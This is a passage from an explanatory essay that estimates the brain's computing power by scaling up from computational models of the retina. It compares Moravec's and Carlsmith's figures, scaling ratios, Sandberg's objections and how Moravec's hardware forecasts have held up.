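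This is 150 times Moravec's figure and about a sixtieth of the salamander network's 9 trillion.

Counting synapses gives a similar number. Carlsmith reports an estimate by Sarpeshkar (2010) of at least 10 billion FLOP/s, which assumes about a billion synapses in the retina and one multiplication per synapse 12 times per second. Assuming two operations per synapse and 100 steps per second instead gives 200 billion FLOP/s. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since Carlsmith could not tell where the figure of a billion synapses came from.

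The sum of 150 billion leaves out the photoreceptors, synapses that weaken with use, the noise that cells share, and any timing finer than 10 milliseconds. Twenty-five inputs are too few for the widest amacrine cells, and a single unit cannot represent a starburst cell, whose dendrites each prefer a different direction of motion. Baccus noted that a network might need five layers instead of three if processing in the dendrites of amacrine and ganglion cells meant that each type needed two layers, though his laboratory had not yet seen any benefit from more layers. Most importantly, nobody has built a model of this size and shown that it reproduces the retina's output.

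### What each extra computation adds

Several of the retina's computations take little extra processing once a program has calculated the bipolar cells' signals. The table gives rough estimates of the processing required at 100 steps per second.

| Computation | Extra work at each step | Added FLOP/s for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Subunits | Set negative signals to zero before adding, one operation per interneuron | 1 billion |
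| Object-motion sensitivity | Divide the summed input by a shared amacrine signal, about 4 operations per ganglion cell | 0.4 billion |
| Gain control | About 7 operations per ganglion cell | 0.7 billion |
| Synapses that weaken with use | About 6 operations for each of 100 terminals per ganglion cell | 60 billion |
| Light adaptation in cones | About 50 operations for each of 5 million cones | 25 billion |

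The table includes object-motion sensitivity and gain control for every ganglion cell, although only some types need them, and both fit within the 30 spare operations of the middle estimate. The subunits add few operations because a Y cell sums as many inputs as an X cell does, and the program only has to rectify them earlier.

The computing needed to detect object motion depends on how many ganglion cells share the signal from each wide-field amacrine cell. If every ganglion cell had its own wide-field amacrine cell, summing 1,000 subunits, matching the retina would take another 200 billion FLOP/s. But one wide-field cell inhibits many ganglion cells, so a program can calculate its signal once and reuse it. If only 1 per cent of ganglion cells needed a separate sum, this would add 2 billion FLOP/s.

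Motion anticipation and the omitted-stimulus response need few dedicated components. *Distinct inhibitory connectivity motifs could trigger distinct forms of anticipation* models anticipation using a single voltage for each bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cell. Tanaka and colleagues found that the same units of the salamander network produce both effects, so a program with the right units does not need a separate computation for each.

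Of the computations beyond basic filtering, adaptation takes the most FLOP/s, because each synaptic terminal or photoreceptor needs its own changing state. Weakening synapses recover over seconds, so a program could update them ten times per second instead of 100 and reduce their total to 6 billion FLOP/s. The cones need faster updates. Meister thought that a three-variable model captures light adaptation about 80 per cent correctly, and that ordinary feedforward processing would still take most of the computing. The table's daylight figures are consistent with this. At dusk the rods matter too, and giving all 95 million of them the same equations would add 475 billion FLOP/s, more than everything else together. On a dark night, when very few rods are catching photons, a program could avoid much of this by skipping the idle ones.

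A changing state can also replace a much larger filter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested their network only on effects shorter than 400 milliseconds, because its filters reach no further back. The first layer would need ten times as many weights to cover 4 seconds of light in the same way. A simulated synapse that runs down and refills keeps a trace of several seconds with about six operations per step. Baccus expected that his networks could probably be simpler if they included some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms. The networks of Idrees and colleagues have since given this some support, because the best one with a photoreceptor stage had fewer parameters than the best one without it.

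### Evidence from cameras

Engineers have written programs that reproduce object-motion sensitivity, which provide a check on these small numbers. The programs use event cameras, whose pixels signal only changes in brightness. When the camera moves, every edge in the scene produces events, and the program must pick out those caused by moving objects.

Snyder, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Object Motion Sensitivity*, detected object motion with two averaging filters, one small and one large, a subtraction and a threshold. Clerico, Snyder and colleagues (2024) refined the method in *Retina-Inspired Object Motion Segmentation for Event-Cameras*. Their program collects the camera's events over a short period into one black-and-white frame. At each position, it subtracts the average over 8 by 8 pixels from the average over 4 by 4 pixels and reports motion if the difference is large enough.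 The two filters have 80 weights in total, while the trained networks that Clerico and colleagues used for comparison have 30,000 to 4.1 million parameters.

On recordings from a real camera, the program's outlines of moving objects overlapped the true ones by 80 per cent, the same as the best competitor. On simulated recordings it scored 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the best trained network. It did not need training, but Clerico and colleagues set its threshold by hand to 0.96 for one set of recordings and 0.5 for the other. It also missed parts of objects when the background produced far more events than the objects did.

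The program applies its 80 weights at every position, with a multiplication and an addition for each weight, so each output takes about 160 operations. That is close to Moravec's 100 instructions for a single edge or motion detection, although his estimate left this feature out. Computing a million such outputs 100 times per second would take about 16 billion FLOP/s.

The program is simpler than the salamander's circuit in some ways. It subtracts the surround, whereas the salamander divides by it, and its surround is only 8 pixels wide, whereas polyaxonal amacrine cells carry inhibition over long distances. Nobody has compared its output with the spikes of a real ganglion cell. The program is evidence of how much computing it takes to produce the feature, but not of how much it would take to copy the cell.

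The circuit can also go directly into a camera chip. *IRIS* (Yin, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which pixels in the centre of a patch add charge to a small capacitor and pixels in the surround drain it. The circuit sends a spike if enough charge builds up. In the paper's approach detector, brightening pixels raise a voltage and darkening pixels lower it, so sideways movement cancels out, as it does in the mouse's PV5 cell. Both circuits worked in 1,000 simulated copies with random manufacturing differences. *Hardware-Algorithm Re-engineering of Retinal Circuit for Intelligent Object Motion Segmentation* (Sinaga, Clerico and colleagues, 2024) adds four transistors per pixel so that a camera can change the size of the centre and surround while running. The designs in both papers exist only as simulations. *Wandering around* (2025) applies object-motion sensitivity to a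 robot's visual attention.

Transistor counts don't translate into FLOP/s, because these circuits add signals by joining currents at a shared point. But the counts support the view that detecting object motion and approach takes few steps once a circuit has signals for local changes in light.

### Can the missing functions explain the gap?

Carlsmith found it somewhat surprising that the functions Moravec left out would increase the computing needed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. He cited Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist who expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate. He also compared the salamander network with an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. Run ten times per second, the classifier takes about 10 billion FLOP/s for an image with 150,000 input values, while the salamander network takes 20 billion for a patch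 of 2,500 pixels. He thought it plausible that the classifier also does part of the retina's job, such as detecting edges.

The comparison favours the classifier, because it runs a tenth as often as the network and can discard the position and timing of most of its input. At 100 images per second, it would still use about a thirteenth as much computing per input value as the network. This is consistent with the other signs that the network's first layer is wasteful.

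The estimates above allow a rough breakdown of the gap. Going from 10 to 100 steps per second accounts for a factor of 10. Giving each interneuron and ganglion cell its own filter, then adding adaptation in the cones and synapses, brings the total to about 240 billion FLOP/s, another factor of 24. These steps explain a little over two of the four or five orders of magnitude. The salamander network uses about 40 times that total, and the recurrent one about 400 times, but the remaining gap corresponds to no known function of the retina. Most of it probably comes from filters that store every weight separately, very short time steps, and running a whole network for one cell.

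This supports Carlsmith's doubt only if the 240 billion is enough, which is untested. The trained networks have at least predicted real spikes, though in limited conditions and for few cell types. Carlsmith gave the estimates based on these networks little weight, but allowed that matching the retina over all images and light levels could take even more computing. The most direct test would be to shrink a network step by step, replacing its large weights with separable filters and adapting synapses, until its predictions for each cell type got worse.

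## Scaling from the retina to the whole brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power that start from the retina rest on three premises:

1. A computer can do the retina's work with $X$ FLOP/s.
2. The brain is $N$ times as large as the retina.
3. A piece of brain needs about as much computing as an equally large piece of retina.

The brain then needs $X \times N$ FLOP/s. If brain tissue needs $k$ times as much computing as retinal tissue of the same size, the formula becomes

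$$C_{\text{brain}} = k \times X \times N$$

and the argument assumes that $k$ is about 1. Candidates for $X$ include Moravec's 1 billion for detecting edges and motion, about 240 billion for a program with a filter for every interneuron and ganglion cell, and 10 trillion and 100 trillion for the two trained networks.

### How many retinas make a brain?

Carlsmith collected values of $N$ for five measures of size. The standard figures for the brain are 86 billion neurons, 20 watts and $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, which *Hostages* (2026) repeats in a comparison of brains and artificial networks.

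| Measure | Retina | Brain | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 million, or about 10 million without photoreceptors | About 100 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Energy use | A few milliwatts | 20 watts | 4,000 |
| Mass or volume | 0.02 to 0.4 grams | 1,500 grams | 4,000 to 100,000 |
| Synapses | 1 billion | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ | 100,000 to 1 million |

Estimates of how much heavier the brain is than the retina vary because they use two very different weights for the retina. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), Moravec counted only the image-processing layer, which is a tenth of a millimetre thick and about two centimetres across. He put its weight at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. *Vision*, a Stanford University laboratory page on artificial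 retinas, gives half a gram for the full thickness of half a millimetre.

A better figure for the area removes some of this disagreement. A flat disc two centimetres across covers only about 310 square millimetres, while a human retina covers about 1,100, less than half of Sarpeshkar's figure. With the correct area, Moravec's thin layer weighs about 0.11 grams, which makes $N$ about 14,000. The full thickness weighs about 0.55 grams, which makes $N$ about 2,700. Which thickness to use depends on what $X$ includes. Moravec's billion leaves out the photoreceptors' work, so he was right to leave out their weight, but an estimate that includes adaptation in the cones should include that weight.

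Scaling by neuron count has a different weakness, because it assigns about 80 per cent of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that is important for movement. The cerebellum has that share of the brain's neurons, about 69 billion, but only about 10 per cent of its mass, and it uses less than 10 per cent of its energy.

The synapse ratio is the largest because a brain neuron has over a thousand synapses on average, while a retinal cell has about ten. It is also the least certain, since it depends on a figure of a billion retinal synapses whose source has not been traced. The energy ratio seems more certain, but Stanford University puts the retina's power use at a tenth of a watt, which would make $N$ only 200.

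Moravec recalled in 2004 that he first scaled up by neuron count, in the mid-1980s, and got 10 trillion operations per second for the brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion. His figure for the retina stayed at a billion, so the whole tenfold increase came from the scaling factor $N$.

### Where the range comes from

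The table multiplies each retina figure by each value of $N$. The results are in FLOP/s, and $10^{15}$ is a thousand trillion.

| Scaled by | Edges and motion ($10^9$) | One filter per cell ($2.4 \times 10^{11}$) | Salamander network ($10^{13}$) | Recurrent network ($10^{14}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{14}$ to $2 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ |
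| Energy | $4 \times 10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Mass or volume | $4 \times 10^{12}$ to $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ to $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ | $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ |
| Synapses | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ | $2 \times 10^{16}$ to $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ |

The results run from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$, a factor of 100 million. Estimates of the retina's computation contribute a factor of 100,000 and $N$ a factor of 1,000, so better models of the retina could narrow the range a great deal. If the estimate with one filter per cell proved right, the range would shrink to between $2 \times 10^{14}$ and $2 \times 10^{17}$, and all of the remaining spread would come from $N$.

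### Sandberg's objections and Moravec's reply

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) includes an exchange between Moravec and Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a roadmap for simulating whole brains. Sandberg said the retina could bias Moravec's estimate because it is highly optimised and fairly uniform. He argued that the retina has to be a flat sheet, which lengthens the distances between cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He also thought the tissues differed too much to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

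Sandberg estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Multiplying the retina's billion instructions per second by that ratio gives 1 to 10 trillion, which would make Moravec's figure of 100 trillion for the brain 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg concluded instead that it might be 10 to 100 times too small. His separate estimate, based on signals passing between groups of about 100 cortical neurons, was higher than Moravec's, at $10^{16}$ instructions per second.

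Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a convincing counterpart in computing. But he defended scaling by volume. Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximise useful computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. The cerebellum supports him, since its neurons are numerous but each uses little material and energy.

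He was less sure whether the retina was more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. Vision is vital and the retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed more computing into it than into most tissue, which would make his brain estimate too high. But evolution has more freedom to find good designs in tissue that doesn't need to be transparent, which would make the estimate too low.

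### Does brain tissue need more computing?

Several differences suggest that a unit of brain needs more computing than a unit of retina. One is that the brain learns much more. Meister told Open Philanthropy that researchers had looked for sophisticated learning in the retina, such as storing images, and had not found it. The computing needed for learning may be modest, however. Gradient descent, the usual method of training artificial networks, takes about twice as much computing as running them, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards suggested to Carlsmith that the brain's learning might need about ten times as much as its basic signalling.

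Signals in the retina mostly flow one way, while brain regions constantly send signals back to each other. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that this feedback could make the timing of spikes matter to within a millisecond. A model with 10-millisecond steps would then need ten times as many steps. Processing within dendrites might add a factor of two, by Meister's estimate for the cortex's large pyramidal cells, or about five, by a figure Baccus recalled. Multiplying the low figures gives a $k$ of 2 × 10 × 2 = 40, and multiplying the high ones gives 10 × 10 × 5 = 500.

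Cortical neurons can also have tens of thousands of inputs each. This raises $k$ if $N$ is a ratio of neurons, but a ratio of synapses already includes these inputs, so raising $k$ as well would count them twice.

Other differences lower $k$. Most retinal neurons do not fire spikes, so a program has to update their connections at every step, perhaps 100 times per second. Carlsmith thinks a typical brain neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second. If a program needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, a brain synapse needs at most a hundredth as much computing as a retinal one. The brain also seems to use many noisy neurons to represent the same quantity, which a computer would not need to do. Meister expects AI systems with human-level abilities to use methods better suited to silicon and to need less computing than scaling from the retina would suggest.

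The retina researchers were fairly sympathetic to scaling up. Meister did not think the retina, which probably uses nearly every known neurotransmitter, was especially simple. He was open to scaling up from it to get an upper limit for the brain, but had not done the calculation. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that the retina was a "very reasonable null hypothesis" for the brain, because what researchers discover in the retina tends to be found in the brain 20 to 40 years later. He thought the retina and the brain probably differed in learning only by degree, and he did not expect some types of neuron to be much more complex than others, but he said he was biased as a retina expert. Baccus said "maybe" to scaling up and suggested comparing volumes.

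These opinions make $k = 1$ a reasonable starting assumption, but nobody has measured $k$. The arguments above allow values from about a hundredth to several hundred, which is wider than the thousandfold range for $N$.

### Why Carlsmith preferred to count synapses

Carlsmith's main method counts spikes arriving at synapses instead of scaling up from the retina. Multiplying $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ arrivals per second. At 1 to 100 operations per arrival, that is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Simple models of when $10^{11}$ neurons fire cover the same range. He judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

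He gave the retina estimates less weight because it is uncertain how much computing it would take to replicate the retina fully, and because the rest of the brain differs from it. Counting synapses avoids both problems, since it uses figures for the brain itself. He treated the high results from the trained networks, $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$, as weak evidence that his range might be too low. Meister, too, thought that multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them was roughly the right approach.

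The retina method at least starts from what the tissue accomplishes, whereas a count of parts can be a poor guide to computing power. Carlsmith illustrated this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real capacity of about $10^{14}$. Moravec made a similar objection to counting switching events in neurons, because the same number of events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

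Both methods aim to find a sufficient amount of computing, which may be far more than the minimum. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates mostly no longer use the retina. Two start from Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so they don't independently support it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises the figure to about $3 \times 10^{16}$ on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it unchanged.

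Other estimates start from counts of neurons or synapses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, based on counts of synaptic events, and reports published figures from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$, depending on which events count as operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. For 86 billion neurons, that gives $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. The maximum rate is at least a thousand times Carlsmith's average rate, which helps explain the higher result.

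*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also counts operations per neuron and synapse. It cites the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, which estimates that simulating a human brain takes $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Counting the brain's own parts has therefore not given a narrower range than scaling up from the retina.

### Moravec's forecast in hindsight

Moravec also predicted when computers would match his estimates of the brain's computing power. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. After raising the target to 100 trillion, he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. In his 1998 paper, he wrote that suitable hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

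Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and had a peak speed of about 100 trillion FLOP/s, ten times his original target at that price. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 with a peak speed of about 105 trillion FLOP/s. That is within a factor of two of his later price target, five years early. These chips do many simple calculations in parallel, so their peak speeds are not strictly comparable with the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer, suggested in the 1998 commentary that the cheap machine might not be a general-purpose computer.

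This success mainly supports Moravec's extrapolation of computer prices. He used the retina only to set the target for computing power, and the forecast date depends only weakly on that target when prices fall exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a target ten times higher delays the date by five years, and one a hundred times higher delays it by ten. A forecast for "the 2020s" could therefore come roughly true even if $N$ or $k$ were badly wrong.

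Moravec proposed a better test in Scientific American. If robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skill, his assumption that power leads to ability would be wrong. He expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with the abilities of a lizard, running 20 billion instructions per second, would vacuum, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Desktop computers were more than halfway to that speed in 2008, but no such robots went on general sale by 2010. Either he underestimated a lizard's computing power or the software was missing, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

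A machine that succeeded would show that its computing power was enough for those tasks, but it could work quite differently from a brain, so it would not show whether brain tissue needs as much computing as retina. A more direct check is to estimate the computing for another part of the brain. Carlsmith tried this with the primary visual cortex, which contains roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's neurons. The image classifier that he compared with the salamander network uses about 10 billion FLOP/s. If it did all the work of the primary visual cortex, scaling up by number of neurons would give only 0.3 to 3 trillion FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so this figure probably leaves out much of its work.
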